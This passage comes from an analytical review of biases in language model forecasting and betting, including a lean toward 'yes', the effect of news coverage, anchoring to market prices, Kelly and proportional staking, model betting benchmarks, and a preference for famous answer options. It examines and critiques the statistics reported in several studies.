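A model that gives 18% to events with a 10% chance may be overrating longshots, or it may have a tendency to answer "yes", which researchers first reported in 2024 in studies that pooled the forecasts of several models. The two are easy to confuse because many forecasting questions ask whether something unusual will happen, so a lean toward "yes" raises the probabilities the model gives to longshots. The same lean would look like a favorite bias on questions about likely events.

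Asking the negated question separates the two explanations. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and a researcher asks in separate conversations whether it will happen and whether it will fail to happen:

| Forecaster | Event happens | Event fails to happen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Hedges toward 50% | 18% | 82% | 100% |
| Leans toward "yes" | 18% | 98% | 116% |

The hedging model's two answers still add up to 100%, but those of the model that leans toward "yes" do not. The researcher can subtract the second answer from 100% and average the result with the first. For the model that leans toward "yes", this gives (18% + 2%) / 2, or 10%, which removes the error. For the hedging model, it gives 18%, so the error remains.

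Yang and colleagues tried this average on 100 events with five models. It reduced the calibration error for four of them, which the researchers take as support for the view that models are overconfident in "yes". But averaging any two forecasts can also help by canceling random errors. Their separate test of averaging forecasts from four differently worded prompts helps check that explanation. The average with the negated question had a lower calibration error than the four-prompt average for all five models. The difference was substantial for Claude Sonnet 4 (0.028 against 0.043) and Grok 4 (0.101 against 0.117), but 0.002 or less for the other three. A lean toward "yes" is therefore plausible for some models but hard to detect in others.

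In the newer data from Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 often gave incompatible probabilities for a question and its negation. The root-mean-square gap between their sum and 100% was about 22 percentage points overall, about 28 for questions from prediction markets and 13 for those from data series. This measure treats sums of 80% and 120% alike, so it doesn't show whether the model leaned toward "yes". Such a lean could make each answer at most about 11 points too high on average, and only if it caused the whole gap.

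Random differences between runs can't account for all of the inconsistency. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared errors by 42% in a combined measure that also covers questions with several possible outcomes. If all the errors were random, averaging should have reduced them by about 90%. The remaining errors recur from run to run. They could come from a bias toward "yes", or from evidence the model finds when answering one version of a question but not the other.

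Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to read all the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This reduced the squared error between questions and their negations by 89% and improved the Brier score by 9%. Without the reasoning as input, the Brier score improved by less than 3%. The reasoning apparently helps the model judge which of two incompatible forecasts is more reliable.

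Listing every outcome in the same prompt avoids much of the problem. Prophet Arena does this, and more than 99% of the time, the models' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to about 100%. A model can't overrate every candidate in an election if its probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a list removes a general lean toward "yes". The model can still overrate the weak candidates and underrate the favorite, so a longshot bias can remain.

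A lean toward "yes" could also explain why some evidence points to hedging and some to overconfidence. Suppose the calibration slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.5. Events forecast at 80% then happen 71% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. Events forecast at 20% happen 13% of the time, which looks like hedging. Lu's results fit only the first half of this pattern. The models were overconfident about likely events, but their forecasts below 10% were about right.

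### Rumors and recent events in the news

The news a model retrieves can have a similar effect. Reporters write about what might happen, and rarely about the absence of a tariff or a strike. A model that treats the amount of coverage as evidence will overrate events that get a lot of it.

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on 150 questions with and without news. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model correctly answered "no", citing precedent and political obstacles. After reading headlines from April and May that called such a rise likely, it switched to "yes". Another question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, and news about record highs again changed a correct "no" to "yes".

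News can also change how a model interprets a question. One question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, a model interpreted MATS as an academic program that usually opens applications then, and correctly answered "yes". When given search results that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model changed its answer to "no". This resembles a popularity bias, since the better-known meaning replaced the one that fit the question.

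News changed average accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% without it to 62.2% with it. Only GPT-5 improved overall. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 47% to 59% in finance and fell from 63% to 49% in entertainment. With 25 questions per subject, these changes are only suggestive.

The paper's probability scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, but its reported Brier score was 0.40. If every probability is on the same side of 50% as the model's answer, the squared error is at most 0.25 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average can't exceed 0.34. The calculation may have treated the model's confidence in some "no" answers as the probability of "yes".

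Levy gives a more extreme example, a question about whether either side would break the ceasefire between Israel and Iran by July 11, 2025. The news summary wrongly stated that missile exchanges on the day of the announcement had settled the question, and a model gave "yes" a probability of 100% when the market price was 0.6 cents.

Better searching can reduce these errors. In *AIA Forecaster*, a model without search scored 0.1230 on ForecastBench. Adding results from a few fixed searches with one search provider improved the score only to 0.1217. Letting the model choose follow-up searches, with the better provider, improved it to 0.1140. The limited benefit of news in some experiments may therefore reflect poor retrieval as well as poor judgment.

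### Starting from the market price

If a price already reflects most of the available information, a model can use it as a starting forecast and adjust only when the evidence justifies it. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested this on Kalshi contracts about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call, such as "tariffs" at Amazon. The prompt instructed the model to decide whether the price was too high, too low or fair, and to lean toward the price when uncertain.

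River Markets, a company that took part in the research, reports results for 856 contracts from 2025, with forecasts made a week before each call:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with the question only | 0.2635 |
| Model with news | 0.2372 |
| Model with the previous call's transcript and news | 0.1991 |
| Same material plus the price, with no instruction on its use | 0.1674 |
| Same material, with an instruction to start from the price | 0.1470 |
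| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% the forecast that started from it | 0.1392 |

Given only the question, the model was less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%. Giving it the market price improved its accuracy a great deal, and telling it how to use the price helped further, but its revisions of the price were still less accurate on average than the price itself. Only the weighted average beat the market, by 0.001. The 856 contracts came from 70 earnings calls, so their results were not independent.

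The model did best where the market was least sure. When the price was between 60 and 70 cents and the model put the chance below 50%, the model was right to reject the market's favorite 62.5% of the time. This figure may rest on few contracts, but it is evidence against an automatic preference for favorites in that price range.

Taking a weighted average of the model's probability and the market price also reduces the effect of any bias in the model. If the model rates every favorite 10 points above its price, giving the model a 30% weight reduces the error to 3 points. But the average keeps almost all of the market's error, so a model that stays close to the price will underrate political favorites wherever the market does.

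Researchers can correct the price first and then test whether a model adds anything. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on 4,974 questions. Recalibrated outside probabilities scored 0.0757 without a language model, and a system that also used the model's forecasts scored 0.0732, a small gain over recalibration alone. Without that baseline, a model could appear to add new information when it had only corrected a known bias in the probabilities it started from.

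## What models do when they stake money

A language model can agree with the market about which team will probably win and still bet on the other team. In the earlier match, the odds were 1.50 on the stronger team, 4.20 on the draw and 7.00 on the weaker team. Suppose a model gives these results chances of 60%, 22% and 18%, so that it has the same favorite as the market. By its own probabilities, a dollar bet on the favorite returns 90 cents on average, a dollar on the draw returns 92 cents, and a dollar on the weaker team returns $1.26. A betting agent, meaning a language model that chooses stakes as well as forecasts, would back the weaker team. Its bets would then seem to lean toward longshots even though its picks seem to lean toward favorites.

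### Why the most attractive bets are often mistakes

Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and the event has a 5% chance. A model that estimates 8% calculates an expected return of 60%, because 8 is 60% more than 5. If the model makes the same three-point error on a contract that costs 50 cents, it calculates an expected return of only 6%.

Because of this difference, a forecaster's bets can lean toward longshots even when its forecasts do not. For example, an agent might be offered 100 contracts at 5 cents and 100 at 50 cents, all correctly priced. The model's estimates are three percentage points too high half of the time and three points too low the other half. The agent buys any contract, "yes" or "no", with an estimated return of at least 10%. At 50 cents, the estimated return on either side is never more than 6%. At 5 cents, an estimate of 8% gives "yes" an estimated return of 60%, while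 an estimate of 2% makes "no" look worth 98 cents when it costs 95, a return of about 3%. The agent therefore buys only the 50 longshots that the model overrates, so every bet is a mistake. After Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer, each bet loses about 6% on average.

Errors are probably smaller near 0% and 100% than in the middle, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. An error that multiplies the odds of an event by 1.65 turns 5% into 8% and 50% into 62%. The apparent returns are 60% and 24%, so the longshot still looks better.

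Telling an agent to allow for fees does not solve the problem either. A prompt in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a framework for testing trading agents on past prediction markets, tells agents to trade only when the expected value exceeds the fees. The fee for accepting an offer is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract but only 0.33 cents on a 5-cent one. An error of one percentage point in the agent's probability estimate is therefore enough to trigger a trade at 5 cents but not at 50 cents.

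### The Kelly stake

An agent also has to decide how much to bet. The best-known rule comes from John Kelly, who published it in 1956. If a bettor stakes a share f of the bankroll on a contract with price q, the bankroll is multiplied by 1 − f + f/q after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Kelly's rule chooses the f that gives the highest average logarithm of this multiplier, and so the fastest long-run growth. For a bettor who believes the chance is p, the answer is

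f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Applied to the two errors above, the rule gives these results for a bankroll of $100:

| | Price 5%, estimate 8% | Price 50%, estimate 53% |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent return | 60% | 6% |
| Kelly stake | $3.16 | $6.00 |
| Contracts bought | 63 | 12 |
| Average loss of growth if the price is right | 0.70% | 0.18% |

The Kelly rule works against the bias toward longshots, because it stakes about half as much on the longshot even though that bet looks ten times as good. But if the prices are right, the longshot bet still reduces the growth of the bettor's money about four times as much as the even bet does, because the rule overbets by more relative to the risk. Many professional bettors therefore use fractional Kelly, which stakes a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, such as a quarter.

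### Bets on the 2026 World Cup

The World Cup study by Ding and colleagues shows how far bets can depart from forecasts. Besides giving probabilities for each match, the four models could stake up to $100 of virtual money on one result. The table counts a bet as "against the market" if it backed anything other than the result the market rated most likely, including a draw:

| Bettor | Bets | Total staked | Return | Bets against the market | Return on those bets |
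|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |
| ChatGPT | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |
| $100 on every favorite | 104 | $10,400 | +10.0% | 0% | |

Claude and Grok made almost the same forecasts, but Claude placed most of its bets against the market and Grok hardly any. At least in the first 18 matches, Claude gave favorites slightly lower probabilities than the odds implied. Small gaps like these make draws and underdogs look like good value. Claude also tended to stake more when it was less confident in the result it backed (a correlation of −0.20). Grok's stakes rose with its confidence (0.85), as they would for a bettor who only wants to back winners.

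Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market lost money for every agent, and that agents that did so more often performed worse. Their figures don't fully support either claim. Grok made money on its against-market bets, though it placed only five. ChatGPT bet against the market more often than Gemini but had a higher return per dollar.

The losses are also weak evidence that such bets were bad value. Claude made only about 42 of them. If the typical odds were 4.00 and the stakes were equal, the return would have a standard error of about 26 percentage points, so a 24% loss is consistent with an expected loss no larger than the bookmaker's margin. The share of bets against the market is more informative because it reflects the agents' choices and does not depend on the results.

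The flat bet on favorites won $1,041, more than any agent, although Grok earned slightly more per dollar bet. Favorites did unusually well in this tournament. If every match had been like the example with odds of 1.50, and the implied chances had been correct, 104 bets of $100 would have lost about $470 on average, with a standard deviation of about $740. The actual gain is about two standard deviations above that average. Betting on every favorite at another tournament could easily lose money, and Grok's profit came mostly from the same favorites.

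### A season of Premier League betting

In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five models bet through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five runs each. The models received past results, player statistics and odds, and wrote their own programs to predict matches. On each matchday they had to place at least one bet, which could be on a win, a draw or the number of goals. They received new results after each matchday.

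| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 |

Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. These returns are shares of the starting bankroll, so they depend on how much the agents bet as well as how well they chose. With a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, betting at random would lose about 5% of the money staked, on average. An agent that stakes its bankroll many times over can lose most of it through the margin alone.

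Grady and colleagues found systematic errors in the probabilities of draws or longshots in 22 of the 25 runs. They don't say how many runs overrated these outcomes and how many underrated them, but the cases they describe mostly involve overrated underdogs. On the opening day, Burnley, newly promoted from a lower division, played Manchester City, the reigning champions. The odds of 8.00 on Burnley implied a 12.5% chance of winning before removing the bookmaker's margin. A program written by Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance at 40.1%, which made the bet's expected return appear to be 221%. Claude staked £17 of its £220 on Burnley and smaller sums on a draw and on a low-scoring match, and lost all three bets.

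Other runs made similar mistakes. A Kimi K2.5 run calculated an apparent return of 233% on Sheffield United, the weakest team in the league, because its program relied on the club's record since 1993. A GLM-5 run gave every match a 25% chance of a draw, though about 22% of that season's matches ended in one. Another GLM-5 run turned £220 into £464 with winning bets on longshots, then kept betting on underdogs and ended with £155.

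Such cases don't prove that the programs overrated longshots in general. A program that gives Burnley a 5% chance instead of 12.5% is also wrong, but that error doesn't lead to a bet on Burnley. Since agents bet on the outcomes their programs overrate, the losing bets would be mostly on overrated underdogs even if the errors went both ways. To measure the bias, a researcher would have to compare the programs' probabilities with the odds for every match, including the ones the agents didn't bet on.

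Longshots also account for some of the profits. The most profitable GPT-5.4 run won £77.76 from a single bet at odds of 10.00, slightly more than its total profit for the season.

### Whose probabilities were they?

The errors in these runs came mainly from the statistical programs, not directly from the language models' judgment about football. Because the models might remember the results of a past season, Grady and colleagues required agents to follow a rules-based strategy and warned that they would otherwise be banned from betting. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0 but decided that it had to rely on its program.

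The programs performed worst on promoted teams because they had little recent data on them. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, before the data began. In several runs, Claude noticed that its program was wrong about the promoted teams but followed it anyway, on the grounds that it had chosen that approach. Claude's own judgment was apparently closer to the market's than the probabilities it bet on.

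KellyBench is therefore better evidence about how agents handle doubtful estimates than about how language models rate favorites. Agents often failed to act on what they had worked out. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three documents that correctly identified its errors on draws and home teams, but it never changed the program. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly rule but didn't use it when placing bets.

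A person with two years of experience in modeling football, given a week for the same task, earned 5.1%. This bettor tested about 260 predictors, kept fewer than 10 and placed only 39 bets. Rejecting predictors that might have worked by luck directly guards against selecting errors. But the profit is weak evidence of skill, because 39 such bets would lose money 38% of the time even if the bettor's own probabilities were right.

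### Trading with real money

Live trading prevents agents from relying on remembered results and lets them use their own judgment. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, with returns from −16.0% for GLM-4.7 to −30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They lost much less on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the markets on the exchange instead of a fixed list. Over four weeks on Polymarket, five models lost between 0.1% and 2.7%, and the sixth made no trades.

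Zhang and colleagues report how often each model's bets won, but win rates can't show a lean toward favorites or longshots without the prices paid. On Polymarket, for example, an early version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of the positions it held until the result was known but lost 1.85% overall, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% of such positions and lost 0.09%. GLM-4.7 may have bought cheap longshots, or it may have sold its better positions early, since the win rate excludes those sales.

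Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi were on the weather. That market tends to overprice longshots days ahead and favorites in the last hours, so a lean toward longshots could lose money early and make money late. A useful analysis would group the trades by price and time left, and compare each group's win rate with its average price.

### Betting in proportion to the gap

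How much an agent stakes can matter as much as how well it forecasts. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, propose a rule that fits the Brier score. The bettor buys 2(p − q) contracts, where p is the forecast and q the price, or buys "no" contracts if the result is negative. If the true chance is t, the expected profit before costs is

2(p − q)(t − q) = [(t − q)² − (t − p)²] + (p − q)²

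The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last part is the squared gap between the forecast and the price, which can't be negative. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore makes a profit on average, if trading costs are low enough.

The rule also limits spending on longshots. For a three-point gap between forecast and price, the bettor buys the same number of contracts at any price, and so spends ten times as much on 50-cent contracts as on 5-cent ones. Under the Kelly rule, the bettor would spend only about twice as much.

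Gu and colleagues tested several betting rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models for events on Kalshi and Polymarket. With Claude Fable 5, the proportional rule returned 29% on the money staked, 48 percentage points more than betting only on the largest gap in each event. The Kelly rule lost everything with Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it made more than twelve times the stake, but the 95% interval runs from near-total loss to a gain of more than a millionfold. The tests used actual buying and selling prices but assumed that the bets would not move them, so real returns would probably be lower.

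A forecaster can profit even when it is less accurate than the market price. One version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate but still gained 16.8% under the proportional rule. In the earlier example of a 50-cent contract with a true chance of 60% and a forecast of 90%, the formula gives −0.08 for the accuracy part and 0.16 for the squared gap, which add up to a profit of 0.08.

The study also compares each model's win rate when it disagrees with the market slightly and when it disagrees a lot. The win rates of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 fell steeply with larger disagreements, as one would expect if their largest disagreements were mostly errors. Those of Gemini 3 and a Claude Opus model stayed about the same. But cheap contracts win less often even when they are good value, so the comparison has to be adjusted for price before it can show whether the models overrate longshots.

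The researchers, one of whom works for Kalshi, also ran a small live trial in April and May 2026. Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67 in 26 days by trading in 129 markets with a version of the proportional rule. Leaving out the three best and three worst trades lowers the gain from 80% to 24%. The trial shows the rule can make money after fees, but the size of the profit depends heavily on luck with so few trades.

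### Mixing the forecast with the price

Averaging the model's estimate with the market's lowers the apparent return on each bet. With equal weights, an estimate of 8% for a 5-cent contract becomes 6.5%, and the apparent return falls from 60% to 30%. For a 50-cent contract that the model puts at 53%, the return falls from 6% to 3%. The longshot's apparent return is still ten times as high, so averaging doesn't change which bet an agent prefers. It helps only if the agent skips bets below a minimum return or uses the average to set its stake.

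For a single contract, setting a Kelly stake from the average of the model's estimate and the market price is exactly the same as fractional Kelly. If the model's estimate has a weight of one quarter, the averaged forecast is a quarter as far from the price, and the stake is a quarter as large. The loss from an error falls much faster than the stake. In the 5-cent example, lost growth drops from 0.70% to about 0.05% per bet. The agent also gains less if the model is right.

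In one KellyBench run, a Claude agent lost its bets on Burnley's match and then replaced its program with one that averaged its forecasts with the bookmaker's. Its bankroll, which had fallen as low as £135, recovered to £219, almost exactly where it began. The averaging may have helped, but the agent changed its statistical method at the same time, and this was only one run.

Halldórsson's master's thesis, *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets* (2026), tested combining model forecasts with market prices on Polymarket. An equal mix of the market price and the average forecast of several models was more accurate than the models alone but less accurate than the price alone. A regression that learned weights for each model and the price seemed to do better, matching or slightly beating the market on the data used to fit it.

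Halldórsson then used the regression to trade, buying one "yes" or "no" contract at each of three stages of every market. On the data used to fit the regression, about 160 trades made $15.58. On markets left out of the fitting, the profit fell to $1.10. Buying the favorite every time made almost four times that. Most of the original profit apparently came from fitting the regression to chance patterns, which is another example of how choosing the best-looking bets selects errors.

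The comparison does not settle whether averaging can work, because some of the models were as old as GPT-3.5 and many of the markets were nearly decided. The median profit from buying a favorite was only 1.6 cents, so a typical winning favorite had cost about 98 cents, which left a model little chance to improve on the price. The average could still beat the price with a better model and more uncertain markets, as it did slightly for the Kalshi contracts on words in earnings calls.

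### A market made up of models

If models made most of the trades, their errors could affect prices. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) simulated markets with ten GPT-5.2 traders each. The event had a true chance of either 5% or 95%, which the traders did not know. Each trader privately saw the results of 200 random trials with the same chance of success, then traded over ten rounds. Because the simulation sets the true chance, pricing errors can be measured without waiting for thousands of real events.

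When the event was four days away, the final price was 2.0 percentage points from the true chance on average, which is 40% of the price of a 5-cent contract. The market did worse than a typical trader could have done alone, since a trader who used the success rate in their own 200 trials would have been off by about 1.2 points on average. Someone who could see all 2,000 trials would have been off by about 0.4 points. Part of the market's error may come from using the price of the last trade, which can differ from the midpoint between the buying and selling offers.

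Maresca mainly studied whether a long wait pushes prices toward 50%, as it should if traders prefer to put their money elsewhere. When the event was two years away, the average error rose to 2.8 points. Paying interest on the contracts reduced it to 2.1 points. Theory predicted a much larger effect of the wait, about 6 points.

These averages ignore the direction of each error, so they don't show whether the traders overpriced longshots. Averaging the signed errors separately for the 5% and 95% events would show whether a market of model traders reproduces the bias found at racetracks.

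## Experiments on well-known names and options

The World Cup forecasts could not separate the effect of a team's fame from that of its strength. An experiment can separate fame from merit by keeping a question and its right answer fixed and changing only how famous the wrong options are. If fame doesn't influence a model, its accuracy should stay the same, provided the new options are as easy to rule out as the old ones.

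### Famous wrong answers

For *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) built PopMCQ, a set of 12,210 factual multiple-choice questions. The questions came from four existing collections, and GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each. The team measured each answer's fame by its Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024. Within a question, the most viewed option scores 1, and an option without a page scores 0. On one question, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, who scores 1, over the right answer, Marie de' Medici, who scores 0.36.

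Each question has four options and appears in six versions. The researchers tested 22 open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters:

| Version | Wrong options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5% |
| Popular trap | The three most famous, all more famous than the right answer | 43.8% |
| Gradient | Three of high, medium and low fame, all more famous than the right answer | 42.4% |
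| Direct contest | The most famous and two of medium fame | 40.1% |
| Reverse | Three less famous than the right answer | 43.3% |
| None of the above | The most famous and the two least famous, with "None of the above" as the right answer | 14.5% |

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically choose famous wrong answers over less famous right ones. But average accuracy was slightly higher in the popular-trap version than in the baseline or reverse versions.

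### Results that follow from the design

The conclusion is based mainly on other measures from the popular trap. One headline figure, that models chose famous wrong answers 66% of the time, comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one collection, MuSiQue. Random guessing would choose such answers 75% of the time, because every wrong answer in the popular trap is more famous than the right one.

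Five models were also tested with answer options on questions they had answered correctly without them. In the popular trap, they chose a more famous option in 99.8% of their mistakes, but that was the only kind of mistake they could make. More surprisingly, they got only 52% of these questions right once they saw the options. Attributing this to fame would require knowing their accuracy on the same questions with obscure wrong options.

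Abdallah and colleagues also report a correlation between whether a pick was right and how famous it was, which averaged −0.86 for the 22 models on MuSiQue. When the right answer is always the least famous, random guessing could produce a correlation as strong as −0.75, or stronger if many options tied on fame. The correlation turns positive in the reverse version, which the researchers take as evidence that fame drives the errors, but random guessing would also produce a positive correlation there.

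Falcon-7B answered 26.5% of the popular-trap questions correctly, barely better than guessing, yet its correlation of −0.95 was the strongest of any model family in the study.

### Accuracy as a fairer test

The design does not determine accuracy in this way, so accuracy is a better measure of whether fame misleads a model. These are results on the 874 MuSiQue questions:

| Model | Right answer least famous | Reverse version | Difference (points) |
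|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5% | 44.9% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 41.8% | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.1% | 30.9% | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.6% | 31.0% | −2.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.7% | 67.3% | +8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% | +9.2 |

The open models in the table did no worse in the popular trap, where all the wrong options were more famous, than in the reverse version. On EntityQuestions, the largest collection, the 22 open models averaged 51.0% in the popular trap and 44.6% in the reverse version. One explanation from the researchers is that a world-famous name can be easy to rule out because it has little to do with the question.

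The paper also points out that 29% of the mistakes in the popular trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version. The opposite was more common, at least on EntityQuestions, where models got about 21% of questions right only in the popular trap and about 14% right only in the reverse version.

The reverse version is a weak control, however, because the researchers used random wrong answers whenever a question lacked three that were less famous than the right one. This must have happened often, because the average pick was about as famous as the right answer. If the right answer had always been the most famous option, every mistake would have made the average pick less famous. The comparison could therefore understate the effect of fame.

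The gaps of about nine points for Claude and Gemini are too large to be due to chance and are the best sign of popularity bias in the study. The researchers describe these models as less biased than the open ones because their correlations are weaker, but the accuracy figures suggest the opposite. However, the results for the closed models contain an error. In the popular trap, Claude reportedly picked one of the two most famous options 50.5% of the time, which is impossible because both options are always wrong and Claude was wrong only 41.3% of the time. Gemini's figures conflict in the same way, so the gaps need confirmation.

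### Which wrong answer do models choose?

A model biased toward famous options should choose the more famous wrong answers when it makes mistakes. If mistakes were spread randomly over three wrong options, two thirds of them would fall on the two most famous. In the popular trap, an average of 95% did.

Falcon-7B's results again give reason to doubt that the preference for famous options is this strong. On EntityQuestions, 97% of its mistakes in the popular trap went to the two most famous options. In the baseline, however, it picked from the more famous half of the options 50.6% of the time, about what random guessing would give. A model with no preference for fame in one version is unlikely to have an overwhelming one in another. The measure may be at fault, because it could count almost any mistake as a choice of a famous option if several wrong options tie for the highest fame score.

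When "None of the above" was right, models answered wrongly 85.5% of the time. If their mistakes had been random, 57.0% of all picks would have gone to the two most famous names, and 56.3% did. The researchers emphasize that models chose the most famous name three times as often as the right answer, 34% against 11%. But if the 89% of picks that were wrong had been split evenly among the three names, each would have received about 30%. Fame therefore added about four percentage points to the most famous name's share, and most of the failure comes from a tendency to avoid "None of the above". This tendency varies a lot between models, with Qwen2.5-7B getting 3.2% of these questions right on MuSiQue and DeepSeek-V2-Lite getting 68.6%.

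### Dividing out fame

Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction, PopDebias. It treats the probability p that a model gives an option as the product of two parts, a preference for fame π and a belief φ that does not depend on fame:

p ∝ π · φ, so φ ∝ p / π

The method multiplies each option's probability by 1 − b × (the option's fame divided by that of the most famous option), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here b is the estimated strength of the bias, which a regression predicts for each question from features such as the model's confidence and the fame of its first choice.

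In the researchers' worked example, a model gives 40% to the most famous option and 20% to the right answer, which is 38% as famous. With b set to 0.73, the method multiplies these probabilities by 0.27 and 0.72, which gives 0.11 and 0.14, so the right answer moves ahead. A final step pulls all the probabilities toward equality to reduce overconfidence but doesn't change which option comes first.

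PopDebias raised average accuracy in the popular trap from 43.8% to 75.8%. This gain is little evidence of how well it would work elsewhere, because a rule that always picked the least famous option would be right every time in the popular trap. Falcon-7B rose from 26.5% to 76.2%. It was almost guessing before the correction, so there was little hidden knowledge to uncover, and most of its gain must have come from the fame scores themselves.

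When the wrong options were chosen at random, the gain was 7.2 points. Part of even this gain probably comes from the choice of questions, because most of the right answers in these collections are obscure. The correction could lower accuracy on questions where the famous option is usually right. The correction also requires a fame score for every option, a sample of questions with known answers to fit the regression, and the model's probabilities, which most commercial services do not provide.

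### When a model knows the numbers

A balanced design avoids most of these problems. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two cities has more people. It also asked for each length or population separately, to check whether a model's choice agreed with its own numbers.

In direct comparisons, the models were right much less often than a simple rule that picked the name with the larger of the model's own two estimates. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave better estimates than some much bigger models but made worse choices. For the smallest models, a formula using only fame, word associations and the order of the names predicted the choices better than the models' own estimates did.

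To measure each influence separately, the researchers sorted the comparisons by four yes-or-no properties:

- whether the larger item is also the more famous one
- whether the question names it first
- whether its name is close in meaning to words such as "longest"
- whether the model's own numbers rank the pair correctly

They then sampled equally from all 16 combinations. In this sample, the more famous option is correct exactly half the time and fame is unrelated to the other three properties, so any effect of fame on accuracy comes from the model.

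Models were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more famous one. At an average accuracy of 60%, a ratio of 1.2 would mean about 65% accuracy when the larger item is more famous and 55% when it is less famous. The order of the names had a larger effect than fame for every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. The largest models were about 1.5 times as likely to choose correctly when they had the right numbers.

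Choosing the more famous item can be reasonable, because a model cannot know that its questions come from a balanced sample, and in ordinary life the more famous of two mountains is often the higher one. It is an error when the model has better information. Models with 32 billion parameters made this error less often. They used their own numbers more when those numbers were accurate and the gap between the two items was large, while the smallest models used theirs at nearly the same rate regardless.

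When Lehmann and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason in writing before answering, accuracy also rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. Agreement between the models' choices and their numbers rose by about the same amount but was still far from complete. In some cases the model appeared to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it, and in others its numbers differed from the ones it gave when asked directly. Telling a model to compare two separately obtained estimates might work better than general reasoning, much as asking football fans to predict the margin worked better than asking them to pick a side against the spread.

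### How much merit fame can outweigh

When options are otherwise equal, a model can choose the well-known one every time even if it gives fame little weight. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) showed three commercial models ten skincare products with the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a real, well-known brand name and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

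A perfect record like this does not show how strong the preference is, because even a slight one could decide every choice. To measure it, Chu and Hou gave the unknown brand an increasingly large advantage in tests with two products. They estimated that the models would choose the unknown brand half the time if it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. When the unknown product was clearly better, the models chose it about 97% of the time. In these tests, fame worked as a tiebreaker that a fairly small advantage could offset.

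Models differ in how large a rating advantage an unknown brand needs to beat a known one. With the smallest advantage tested, the unknown brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% of the time with Claude Sonnet. The preference for known brands may be sensible, because a real brand has a reputation that an invented one lacks. However, the unknown brand won 73% of the time when its description cited made-up clinical evidence, even though the product was no better.

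When all the options are real, models often pick something other than the best-known one. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories. In a separate conversation, the models recommended brands and then picked one. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the categories. For running shoes, models most often named Nike but most often picked Brooks. The brand changed from Chrome to Firefox for browsers, and from Walmart to Aldi for supermarkets.

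The first brand a model recalled was usually on its list of recommendations, but the model then picked it only 37% of the time, compared with the 30% expected from a random draw. If popularity bias simply meant choosing the most famous name, the figure would have been much higher.

The two results are compatible. Chu and Hou compared a name the model knew with names it had never seen, while the brands Brooks and Aldi are less famous than their rivals but still familiar. Models may avoid unknown options without preferring the most famous of the known ones. Parikh's results don't show a bias toward smaller brands, because the experiment didn't control for brand quality.

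### Stocks with balanced evidence

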